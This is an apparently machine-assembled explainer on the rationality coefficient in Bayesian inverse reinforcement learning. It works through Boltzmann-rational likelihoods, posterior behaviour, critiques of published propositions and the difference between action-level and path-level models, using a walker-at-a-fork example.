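# The rationality coefficient and the sharpness of the likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

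## What does the rationality coefficient do in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning?

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is a statistical method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. The agent, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a computer program. An observer records its choices and computes a probability distribution over reward functions, which describe its possible aims numerically. To use the choices as evidence about aims, the observer needs some idea of how well the demonstrator chooses. Most of this literature represents this with a single number, the rationality coefficient, usually written β. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, so its choices provide no evidence about its aims. As β grows, it picks better actions more reliably, and each choice is stronger evidence.

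### Rewards, policies and action values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward function assigns a number to each step. The discount factor gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

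A walker at a fork can get home in two steps by the road or in three through the park. The last step of either route, arriving home, has a reward of 10. Each of the two earlier steps through the park has a reward of 1, and the earlier step along the road has a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the road yields 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the park yields 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 10. These totals are the optimal action values at the fork, where Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The difference between two such values, here 1, is called the value gap. A walker who never made mistakes would always go through the park.

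Q* is calculated as if the walker acts optimally afterwards, so it would reflect only the best way through the park even if the park were full of side paths and the walker were likely to get lost.

### The inverse problem

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function R and looks for good behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the behaviour, usually knows how the environment works, and has to infer R. Engineers use it to obtain reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify well by hand, and biologists have used it to study animals.

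Observed behaviour rarely has a unique explanation. The walker may take the park because parks are pleasant, or because they dislike traffic and don't care about parks. If each park step has a reward of 0 and the step along the road has a reward of −1.9, the park is worth 8.1 and the road 7.1. The gap is again 1, so observing more evenings at this fork cannot separate the two explanations. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits, in the weak sense that it makes every action optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy and used heuristics to pick the reward function that best distinguishes the observed policy from other policies.

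*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps all the candidate reward functions and assigns each a probability. In its example, which has four states, the demonstrator keeps returning to state s1. Its preferred action there leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of these three states would explain the behaviour. A probability distribution captures this ambiguity, which a single best guess would hide, as well as the uncertainty that comes from having only a few observations.

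### Ramachandran and Amir's model

The model has a prior, P(R), which is the probability of each reward function R before any observation. The prior may be flat, or it may favour reward functions that are zero in most states. The model also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so it does not cover a demonstrator who is still exploring the environment. Because the policy is fixed, the observations are independent given R, and the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual state-action pairs.

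The last part of the model is the choice probability. Ramachandran and Amir reason that a larger Q*(s, a) makes action a more likely in state s, and that this effect is stronger when the observer trusts the demonstrator more. They make the probability of each observation proportional to exp(α Q*(s, a)), where α, the rationality coefficient, is the "degree of confidence" in the demonstrator's ability to choose actions of high value. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the likelihood of the whole record depends on α times the sum of the Q* values of the observed actions.

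A probability also needs a normalising term, and Ramachandran and Amir carried theirs through as a constant although it varies with R, a step that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, criticised as ad hoc. Later work normalises separately in each state. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does so, and so do Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, whose method learns reward functions from the raw pixels of Atari games. For a record D of states s_t and actions a_t, the likelihood is

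P(D | R) = ∏_t [ exp(β Q*(s_t, a_t)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s_t, b)) ]

where the sum runs over every action b available in the state, and Q* is computed under the candidate R. The fraction is the softmax function, and a demonstrator who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the probability that a system at a certain temperature occupies a state of a certain energy.

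Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each reward function after the observations:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the same for every reward function and only makes the posterior sum to one. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) point out in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the transition probabilities also drop out, because they do not depend on R. The rationality coefficient enters only through the likelihood. It determines how much the probability of an observed choice differs between two reward functions, and so how far that choice can shift the observer's belief from one to the other.

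Adding a constant to all the values in a state changes nothing in the softmax, so only value gaps count. With two actions, the probability of the better one is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)). For the walker, whose gap is 1, this gives:

| β | Takes the park | Takes the road | Odds on the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 148 to 1 |

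Over a thousand evenings, the walker would take the road about 269 times at β = 1 and about 7 times at β = 5. As β goes to infinity, the probability of taking the road goes to zero. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that in this limit an observed choice becomes a hard constraint on the true reward function, which must rank the chosen option at least as high as every alternative.

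### Why an exponential?

Ramachandran and Amir justified their formula by saying that it fits their assumptions and "is easy to reason with". Much older work in psychology and economics derives the same expression in ways that give β different meanings.

In the psychological tradition of Thurstone (1927) and Luce (1959), choice itself is random. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a common version in which each option has a hidden utility that the person perceives with some random error. The walker prefers the park but misjudges it on some evenings. In this version, a low β means that the errors of judgement are large.

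Economists derived the same formula from the opposite premise, that each individual chooses the best option without error. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2000), in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden*, explains the derivation, for which McFadden became known. Utility is the sum of a part v that the analyst can see and a hidden part that the analyst treats as random. If the hidden parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, then the probability that option i has the highest utility is exactly exp(σ v_i) divided by the sum of exp(σ v_j) over all the options. The coefficient σ, which plays the role of β, is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the hidden part. In the walker's case, β = 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.28, which is larger than the value gap, and β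 = 5 to about 0.26. On this reading, the walker on the road chose correctly, for a reason the observer could not see, perhaps rain or an errand.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the effort of deciding. Their agent begins with an initial distribution over actions, p₀, and can shift to another distribution p at a price. It picks the p that maximises

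Σ_a p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the relative entropy between p and p₀, which measures how much information the shift takes, and 1/β is the utility subtracted per unit of information. The solution is p(a) proportional to p₀(a) exp(β U(a)). When thinking takes little effort, β is high and the agent finds the best action. At β = 0, the agent cannot deliberate at all and acts on p₀. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the special case of a uniform p₀, where the Boltzmann rule is optimal for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for investigating them.

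On this account, some unreliability can be optimal, as the walker example shows. At β = 1, always taking the park gains 0.5 in expected value over tossing a coin, but the penalty for choosing it with certainty is 0.69. The 73 to 27 split gains 0.23 with a penalty of 0.11, so the walker does better with it than with either certainty or the coin.

Ignoring the starting distribution p₀ can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference. Suppose the same walker, with the same preference for the park and β = 1, has a habit of taking the road that sets its starting probability at 80%. Ortega and Braun's formula then gives the park a probability of only 40%. An observer who used the ordinary softmax, which leaves out p₀, would conclude from the walker's choices that the walker prefers the road.

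Jeon and colleagues also derive the Boltzmann rule for an agent that settles for "good enough". They fix the agent's average shortfall ε from the best available reward and find the choice distribution with the greatest entropy, which is the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond that shortfall. A larger ε gives a smaller β. For the walker, an average loss of 0.27 per evening corresponds to β = 1, and a loss of 0.007 to β = 5.

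These derivations are not evidence that a particular person chooses in this way. Each needs a specific premise to produce the exponential, and a different premise gives a different rule. If the economist's hidden terms follow a normal distribution, for example, the result is the probit model. The exponential also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available, which Debreu objected to in Luce's version in 1960. If a second, equally good gate opens into the same park, the softmax at β = 1 cuts the road's share from 26.9% to 15.5%, although a real walker would probably still see one park and one road.

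### An assumption about the demonstrator

The Boltzmann rule is therefore an assumption the observer makes about how reward leads to behaviour. Skalse and Abate call such an assumption a behavioural model, and they list two other standard ones. The demonstrator may be optimal, or it may maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which again produces a softmax, but over action values that include the future bonuses. Cundy and Filan use a further variant in which the action values allow for the demonstrator's own later mistakes, which would lower the value of entering a park full of wrong turnings. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) mention models in which the demonstrator acts rationally apart from rare lapses. Any of these can replace the Boltzmann rule, and Bayes' rule then works as before with a different likelihood.

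The Boltzmann rule suits random errors that become rarer the more reward they lose. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers people's goals from descriptions of their actions, uses the rule but notes that it covers only non-systematic departures from the best plan. Cundy and Filan describe a systematic one. Someone crossing a city chooses between a taxi and walking, because both have worked well before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be fastest. An observer who assumes a high β may infer that this person enjoys sitting in taxis. Lowering β makes the observer less sure of that conclusion but doesn't lead to the right one.

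The Boltzmann rule also does not describe learning or exploration, though a β that rises over time could imitate exploration. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies demonstrators who are still learning what they like. It models them as applying the rule to their current estimates of the reward, which improve over time.

### Names and symbols

The coefficient has no settled name. Economists call it a scale parameter, as Bierlaire does in the teaching note *Derivation of the logit model*. Some papers divide by a number where others multiply. *Showing versus Doing*, a study of how people teach by demonstration, divides.

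| Source | Symbol | Name or description |
|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Amir | α | degree of confidence; its inverse is the temperature |
| *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | c | degree of confidence |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis | η | inverse temperature |
| Bajgar and colleagues, 2024 | α | rationality coefficient |
| Bajgar and colleagues, 2026 | β | rationality coefficient |
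| *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* | β | rationality parameter, inverse temperature |
| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | β | rationality parameter |
| Skalse and Abate | β | temperature |
| Ortega and Braun | β | resource parameter |
| Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | σ | inversely proportional to the spread of the hidden utility |
| Bierlaire | μ | scale parameter |
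| *Showing versus Doing* | λ, as a divisor | inverse temperature |

Papers use the word "temperature" inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the label. In physics, temperature is the divisor, so a high temperature means more randomness. Skalse and Abate reverse this convention by using "temperature" for a multiplier, and *Showing versus Doing* does so by using "inverse temperature" for a divisor. Its λ = 5 therefore corresponds to β = 0.2, which describes a demonstrator who would take the better of the walker's two paths only 55% of the time.

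## How does the coefficient change the posterior over rewards?

Suppose the walker takes the park on seven evenings out of ten and the road on the other three. The observer considers only two reward functions. Under R_park, the park has a value of 1 and the road has a value of 0. Under R_road, the values are reversed. Before watching, the observer gives each reward function a probability of one half.

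### Seven evenings out of ten

Under R_park, the softmax gives the park a probability of e^β / (e^β + 1) and the road 1 / (e^β + 1). Under R_road the two probabilities swap. An evening in the park is therefore e^β times as likely under R_park as under R_road, and an evening on the road is e^β times as likely under R_road. Multiplying over the ten evenings gives

P(D | R_park) / P(D | R_road) = exp(7β) / exp(3β) = exp(4β)

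The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, exp(4β), and the posterior probability of R_park is 1 / (1 + exp(−4β)).

| β | Posterior odds on R_park | Posterior probability of R_park | Chance of this exact record under R_park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 59.9% | 1 in 849 |
| 0.847 | 30 to 1 | 96.7% | 1 in 450 |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% | 1 in 461 |
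| 5 | 485 million to 1 | 99.9999998% | 1 in 3.5 million |

Every row uses the same ten evenings and changes only the observer's assumption about the walker. At β = 0.1, the observer assumes the walker chooses almost at random, so seven park visits in ten evenings are weak evidence about the reward. At β = 0.847, which is log(7/3), the softmax gives the park a probability of exactly 70% under R_park, matching the walker's actual rate. At β = 5, the observer expects the walker to choose the lower-reward option only about once in 149 evenings. Each evening then shifts the posterior a lot, and because the walker chose the park on four more evenings than the alternative, the posterior strongly favors R_park.

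The last column shows a problem with the near certainty at β = 5. If R_park and β = 5 were both right, the probability of the walker taking the road on three or more of ten evenings would be about 1 in 29,000. The observer is almost sure of a reward function under which the record is very unlikely. This can happen because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, and the record is far less probable under R_road.

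A third candidate changes the result completely. Let R_same give both routes the same value, so that the walker has no preference. The record then has a probability of 1 in 1,024 at every β. With a prior of one third on each candidate, the posterior is:

| β | R_park | R_same | R_road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.0% | 33.2% | 26.8% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 30.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 99.97% | under 0.01% |

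Above a β of about 1.8, the observer's best guess is that the walker has no preference between the park and the road. A β this high assumes that the walker rarely errs, and such a walker would probably not have taken the road three times if they valued the park a full point more.

### At zero and at infinity

At β = 0, the likelihood is the same for every candidate reward and cancels in Bayes' rule, so the posterior equals the prior however long the record is.

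For the opposite limit it helps to rewrite the softmax, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do. Write R(c) for the value of option c under R, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β R(c)):

P(c | R) = 1 / ( 1 + Σ_{c′≠c} exp( β [R(c′) − R(c)] ) )

As β grows, the probability of the chosen option goes to 0 if some alternative is better, because that alternative's exponential grows without bound. It goes to 1 if every alternative is worse, because all the exponentials go to 0. If k options, including the chosen one, tie for best, it goes to 1/k. After a single choice, the limiting posterior therefore includes only the reward functions under which that choice is optimal, each weighted in proportion to its prior probability divided by its number of tied best options. After one evening in the park, R_park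 would have probability two thirds, R_same one third and R_road zero.

Jeon and colleagues describe the same limit geometrically for a choice between two trajectories. If rewards are linear in a set of features, a plane divides the space of reward functions in two, and the observer discards the half that favours the rejected trajectory. At a finite β, the observer only gives that half less weight. Jeon and colleagues' hard constraint differs slightly from the softmax limit because it gives full weight to reward functions that rate both options equally. The reward function that is zero everywhere, which Ng and Russell found fits any behaviour, therefore satisfies every hard constraint. In the softmax limit, it loses half its weight with each choice between two options, so ten evenings in the park cut its weight by a factor of 1,024 relative to R_park.

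Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, analyse a robot arm that learns from a person with a joystick. They assume an infinite β and no ties, which makes every likelihood exactly 0 or 1. In one of their cases the posterior still equals the prior, as it would if the person chose at random. This happens when the robot treats the demonstration it saw as the only one the person could have given, because that demonstration then has probability 1 under every reward function.

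Longer records often contain choices that no single strict ranking can explain, such as seven evenings in the park and three on the road. For large β, the likelihood of each candidate reward then shrinks roughly as exp(−β × L), where L is the total value, under that candidate, that the demonstrator lost by not always choosing the best option. For these ten evenings, L is 3 under R_park, 7 under R_road and 0 under R_same. The posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest L, which is R_park when the only candidates are R_park and R_road, and R_same when all three are included.

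### Does a perfect demonstrator make the true reward likeliest?

Ghosal and colleagues studied how the assumed β affects learning from demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. In their simulations, underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it, and they gave three propositions to explain why.

The first claim, made by Ghosal and colleagues, is that if a demonstrator never errs, the true reward function r* is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the observer assumes. This means that no other reward function gives the observed choice a higher probability. If this were true, underestimating a perfect demonstrator's rationality would be fairly safe.

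A small counterexample shows that it isn't true in general. Suppose the true reward function is R_mild, which puts the park only 0.1 ahead of the road, and the only other candidate is R_strong, which puts it 2 ahead. The walker makes no mistakes and takes the park. With equal priors, the posterior after that one evening is:

| β | P(park) under R_mild | P(park) under R_strong | Posterior of R_mild | Posterior of R_strong |
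|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 88.1% | 37.3% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 98.2% | 35.9% | 64.1% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 100.0% | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

At every positive, finite β, the wrong reward function has the higher likelihood. Someone with a slight preference for the park would often take the road at these values of β, so an evening in the park is more probable if the preference is strong.

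The published proof has two faulty steps. First, it assumes that because no option has a higher reward than the chosen one under r*, no other reward function gives the chosen option a higher reward than r* does. This doesn't follow, because comparing options under r* doesn't limit the rewards that other functions give the chosen option. For example, R_mild makes the park the better route, but R_strong gives the park a higher value. Second, the proof replaces the choice probability with exp(β r(c)), which drops the normalising sum.

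Without that sum, a reward function can gain likelihood just by being large. A candidate that valued the park and the road at 100 each would beat all those above, although it implies no preference at all. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normalising constant as a form of calibration because reward functions gain no advantage from raising the reward of every trajectory. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) gives an example with two trajectories and two tasks, one of which has larger rewards. The method assigns each trajectory to its own task when it includes the normalising constant, but otherwise assigns both to the task with the larger rewards. Ramachandran and Amir also omitted the constant when they proved that their sampling algorithm converges quickly, taking the log posterior under a flat prior to be α times the summed Q* values.

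*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) proves that leaving out the normaliser is harmless when the normaliser does not depend on the reward parameters. R_park and R_road meet this condition because both have the normaliser e^β + 1, so the ratio exp(4β) is the same with or without it. R_mild and R_strong do not, because their normalisers are e^(0.1β) + 1 and e^(2β) + 1.

A narrower version of the proposition holds when all the candidates assign the same set of values to the options and differ only in which option gets which value. The normalisers are then equal at every β and cancel. Under r*, the chosen option has the highest value in the set, so no other candidate can give it a higher one. Both steps of the proof then work, and r* is a maximum-likelihood estimate.

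The experiments of Ghosal and colleagues did not meet this stricter condition. Their candidates assign a reward to each of four tile colours, scaled so that the squares of the four numbers sum to one. This fixes the overall size of a reward function but not the gap between two particular colours. One candidate gives red 0.8 and blue 0.6, a gap of 0.2, while another gives red 0.71 and blue −0.71, a gap of about 1.41. If the first is true and a perfect demonstrator picks red over blue once, an observer who assumes β = 1 assigns a probability of 41% to the true candidate and 59% to the other.

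If rewards are unbounded, a maximum-likelihood estimate may not exist. The softmax with two options is the Bradley–Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2004), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that for some records the fitted probabilities reach 0 or 1, which no finite values can produce. A walker who always takes the park leaves such a record, because widening the gap between the park's reward and the other option's always raises the likelihood.

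With three or more options, a candidate that gives the wrong option the highest value can still make the observed choice more probable than the true values do. For example, the walker might also have a towpath to choose from, with true values of 0.1 for the park and 0 for both the road and the towpath. A rival candidate gives the road the highest value, with 2.1 for the road, 2 for the park and 0 for the towpath. At β = 1, the probability that the walker chooses the park on a given evening is 35.6% under the true values and 44.6% under the rival, so observing that choice favours the rival. At β = 10, the probabilities are 57.6% and 26.9%, so the same observation favours the true values.

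The reversal follows from what the softmax measures at each end of its range. For small β and n options, the log probability of a choice is approximately

−log n + β × (value of the chosen option − average value of all n options)

so the likelihood mostly reflects how far the choice stands above the average. For large β it mostly reflects whether anything stands above the choice. The rival puts the park well above the average and just below the road, which suits a low β and not a high one.

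Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer reward functions with memory, such as one that rewards an agent for reaching an office only with coffee in hand. They warn that if the coefficient is too low, candidates that are less consistent with the behaviour can look more plausible than the true one. They used a coefficient of 50 throughout, but this gave quite similar candidates such different likelihoods that the prior had little effect and the search got stuck. They therefore flattened the likelihood ratios while searching.

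### Does confidence always rise with β?

The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident, and possibly overconfident, as the assumed β increases. Following Jonnavittula and Losey, Ghosal and colleagues measure confidence by Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. Entropy falls as confidence rises, from its maximum when all the candidates are equally likely to zero when one is certain.

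Their proof covers the two extremes of β. At β = 0 with a flat prior, the posterior is flat and its entropy is at its maximum. As β goes to infinity, only the candidates under which the observed choice is optimal keep any posterior probability. Both statements are correct, but they do not determine what happens in between. In the table for R_mild and R_strong, confidence rises and then falls, with entropy dropping from 1 bit to about 0.94 bits near β = 1.9 and then returning to 1 bit. Both candidates keep probability in the limit because both make the park the better route.

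The choice of β changes the posterior only slightly after one evening, but the effect grows with more evenings. If the walker takes the park on ten evenings out of ten, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives R_strong a probability of 99.4%. At β = 50 the probability is 51.7%, and it approaches 50% as β goes to infinity. The observer with the lower β is far more confident, but in the wrong candidate. This mistake would not affect a robot that only had to pick a route, because the park is the better route under both candidates, but it would matter if the robot had to decide whether the park was worth getting wet for.

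A derivative shows why the curve turns. For any candidate R, the rate at which the log-likelihood of a choice c changes with β is

d log P(c | R) / dβ = R(c) − Σ_b P(b | R) R(b)

The sum is the average value that a demonstrator with that β would obtain under R. As β increases, a candidate's likelihood rises as long as the observed choice is worth more than this average. At β = 1, the difference is 0.24 under R_strong and 0.05 under R_mild, so the likelihood of R_strong rises faster. By β = 5, a walker with R_strong would almost always take the park, and the difference is only 0.0001. Under R_mild it is still 0.04, so the likelihood of R_mild now rises faster and the gap narrows.

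If the prior isn't flat, confidence can also fall at first as β rises. Suppose the observer begins 90% sure of R_road, with R_park as the only alternative, and sees one evening in the park. At β = 0 the observer remains 90% sure. At β = 2.2 the evidence offsets the prior and the posterior is 50/50, the most uncertain it can be with two candidates. Above that, a higher β makes the observer more confident in R_park.

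The proposition holds if the prior is flat and the normaliser is the same for every candidate. The posterior is then proportional to exp(β × total value of the observed choices), and its entropy falls as β grows, or stays constant if every candidate gives the observed choices the same total value. R_park and R_road satisfy both conditions, which is why the probability in the first table rises steadily.

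A weaker result holds for any prior when there are two options and the demonstrator always picks the same one. Increasing β raises the likelihood of every candidate reward that ranks the chosen option higher and lowers the likelihood of every candidate that ranks it lower. The total probability that the park is the better route therefore never falls as β increases, although how that total divides between a mild preference and a strong one can shift in either direction.

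Greater confidence can be justified. Jonnavittula and Losey compare the robot's entropy with that of an ideal learner who knows which options the person really had, and they count the robot as risk-seeking only if its entropy is lower than the ideal learner's. A similar comparison makes sense for β, because an observer who correctly assumes that the walker seldom errs should be more confident than one who assumes the walker chooses at random.

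### What does a mistake cost?

The third proposition is that when the demonstrator chooses a suboptimal option, the likelihood of the true reward function decreases exponentially as the assumed β increases. Let c be the chosen option and c* the best one. The normalising sum includes the term for c* and is therefore at least as large as that term, which gives

P(c | r*) ≤ exp( −β [ r*(c*) − r*(c) ] )

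This proof keeps the normaliser, and the bound holds for every β and any number of options. If the walker's true reward function is R_park, an evening on the road has probability at most e^(−β).

The wording of the proposition is a little stronger than the bound. With more than two options, a slightly suboptimal choice can become more likely before it becomes less likely as β increases. For example, if three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, the probability that the demonstrator chooses the one worth 0.9 is 33% at β = 0. It rises to 42% near β = 2.2, because a better chooser avoids the worst option, and falls to 27% at β = 10. The exponential decline dominates only when β is high enough that the demonstrator should be able to tell 0.9 from 1.

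A reward's posterior probability also need not fall when its likelihood does. At β = 5, the three evenings on the road make the record very improbable under R_park, but the seven evenings in the park make it far more improbable under R_road, so R_park remains much more probable than R_road. A reward's posterior suffers when another candidate reward conflicts less with the record.

R_same is such a rival. It already gives the park a probability of one half, and no probability can exceed 1, so a correct choice can at most double the odds of R_park against it. There is no limit to how far a mistake can lower those odds. At β = 1, two evenings in the park are enough to make up for one on the road. At β = 5 it takes seven, and at β = 10, fourteen. This imbalance supports the concern of Ghosal and colleagues about overestimating β better than their claims about perfect demonstrators and rising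 confidence do.

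## What else makes the likelihood sharp?

In the softmax, β always multiplies a value gap, and the observer then multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded choices together. A high β therefore produces strong evidence only if the gaps are large enough or the record is long enough. Ramachandran and Amir show that no Q* can exceed R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward that any state can have. For n observations, the exponent in their likelihood can be as large as

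α × n × R_max / (1 − γ)

The sharpness of the likelihood also depends on the number of observations and the scale of the rewards. Doubling either raises the ceiling on sharpness as much as doubling the rationality coefficient α does. Two papers that both set α to 1 may therefore assume very different demonstrators if their rewards are on different scales.

### How far ahead the demonstrator looks

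Suppose the walker must choose between two flats, and the one beside the park is better by 0.1 a day. If the walker can never move again, the daily differences add up to 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ).

| γ | Value gap | Chance of choosing the better flat at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 99.995% |

At γ = 0.99, the gap is a hundred times the daily difference, and β = 1 describes someone who picks the worse flat about once in 22,000 tries. To assume the same reliability as at γ = 0.9, an observer would have to lower β to 0.1.

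Only lasting differences grow in this way. If the walker can move again the next morning without penalty, Q* includes that move, and the gap between the two flats is 0.1 whatever γ is. A ten-day lease at γ = 0.99 gives a gap of 0.96. At the fork on the way home, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 only increases the gap from 1 to 1.89, because the walk is over in three steps. The same β can therefore imply almost perfect choices when a decision is hard to undo and almost random ones when it is easy to undo, even for the same person in the same environment.

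*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares Bayesian methods on small grids and in a simulation of sepsis treatment, with α = 1 throughout. Its formula for Q* has no discount factor, although its model includes one and its performance measure uses it. Without discounting, any lasting difference in reward adds up to an infinite gap in Q* unless the task ends. Anyone reusing its α = 1 would need to know which γ the program used and when the episodes stopped.

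### Fifty steps or one plan?

The likelihood has one factor for each state-action pair because Ramachandran and Amir assume a fixed policy. But a fixed policy makes the actions independent only for an observer who knows the policy, and here the observer is comparing reward functions without knowing it. The softmax model makes the actions independent given the reward function and β by assuming that these two determine the policy completely. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give a more general model in which several policies are possible under the same reward function and the observer averages over them. Early choices are then evidence about the policy, and so about later choices.

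*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, even though route B is the best. Most people would predict route A for the fifth day. If the observer already knows the reward function, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B with high confidence, because it treats the four choices of route A as unrelated mistakes.

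Counting habitual repetitions as independent choices overstates the evidence. Suppose the walker judges the two routes once, with β = 1 and a gap of 1, and then takes the chosen route for fifty evenings out of habit. Fifty evenings in the park have a probability of 73.1% under R_park and 26.9% under R_road, so the odds on R_park should be 2.7 to 1. An observer who treats the evenings as fifty independent choices would get odds of e^50 to 1, or about 5 × 10^21 to 1.

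Repetition doesn't always make evidence redundant. If the walker had compared the total value of fifty evenings in the park with that of fifty on the road, the gap would have been 50, and a single softmax choice at β = 1 would justify the same e^50. The overcounting comes from assuming fifty separate errors when the walker made only one, which was no bigger than the error in a single evening's choice.

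The same problem arises within one walk if the walker looks at the map once and then follows the plan for fifty steps. If leaving the path would lose the walker the same reward at every step, an observer who divides the walk into a hundred steps instead of fifty squares the likelihood ratio, although the walker has done nothing more. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) avoids this by modelling people as planners with limited time to search. These planners make a plan, follow it for a while and then plan again, so one bad plan can explain a series of bad steps.

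Laidlaw and Dragan address this by applying the softmax to whole policies, so that a policy's probability is proportional to exp(β × its expected return). They update this probability as they watch the person act. In Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup, this predicted people's actions far better than the ordinary Boltzmann rule, and about as well as a model trained on much more data to imitate people. The reward function was known in these experiments, so they are good evidence that a person's choices depend on one another, but they did not test whether the inferred rewards improve. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues still assumed independent actions and called the Boltzmann model standard. A simple correction for overcounting is to raise the whole likelihood to a power below one.

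### Actions or whole routes?

Another common model applies the softmax to whole paths instead of single actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) makes a path's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The paper gives an example with three equally good paths from A to B, where path 3 splits off at the first junction and paths 1 and 2 separate later. A softmax over whole paths gives each a probability of one third. A softmax over actions splits the probability evenly at each junction, so path 3 gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

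A path's probability therefore depends on how many junctions it passes, which Ziebart and colleagues call label bias, a term from earlier work on labelling sequences. It can even make the best path less likely than the worst. Suppose the three paths are worth 0.5, 0.4 and 0. At β = 1 the two models give:

| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Softmax over actions | 32.7% | 29.6% | 37.8% |
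| Softmax over whole paths | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |

The same observation is also stronger evidence in the action model than in the path model. Seeing the walker take path 1 multiplies the odds of these values over three equal ones by 1.31 in the action model and by 1.19 in the path model.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The path model gave the recorded routes about 2.9 times the probability that the action model did, on a geometric average. The difference was smaller when they compared each model's single most likely route with the recorded one. The two routes overlapped for 78.8% of the distance with the path model and 77.3% with the action model. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) repeats the objection to the action model used in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Both models are still in use, and *Multi-Objective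 Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the path model, which covers whole trajectories.

The path model has its own problem when actions have uncertain outcomes. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, restricts the plain exponential formula to environments where each action has only one possible outcome. Ghosal and colleagues explain that people cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance if they don't know what will happen on the way, so they model demonstrations action by action, whereas Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories.

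For environments with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues offer an approximation that weights each action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that could follow it. Suppose one route is always worth 1 and another is worth 2 or 0 with equal probability. Both have an expected value of 1, so a softmax over Q* gives each a probability of 50%. The approximation gives the risky route 60.7% at β = 1 and 98.7% at β = 5, because the exponential makes the good outcome count for much more than the bad one. An observer using this model would therefore expect a highly rational walker to take the risky route, and would treat a preference for the safe route as evidence that the safe route had a higher reward. Ziebart and colleagues say the approximation is reasonable only when randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

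### What counts as an alternative?

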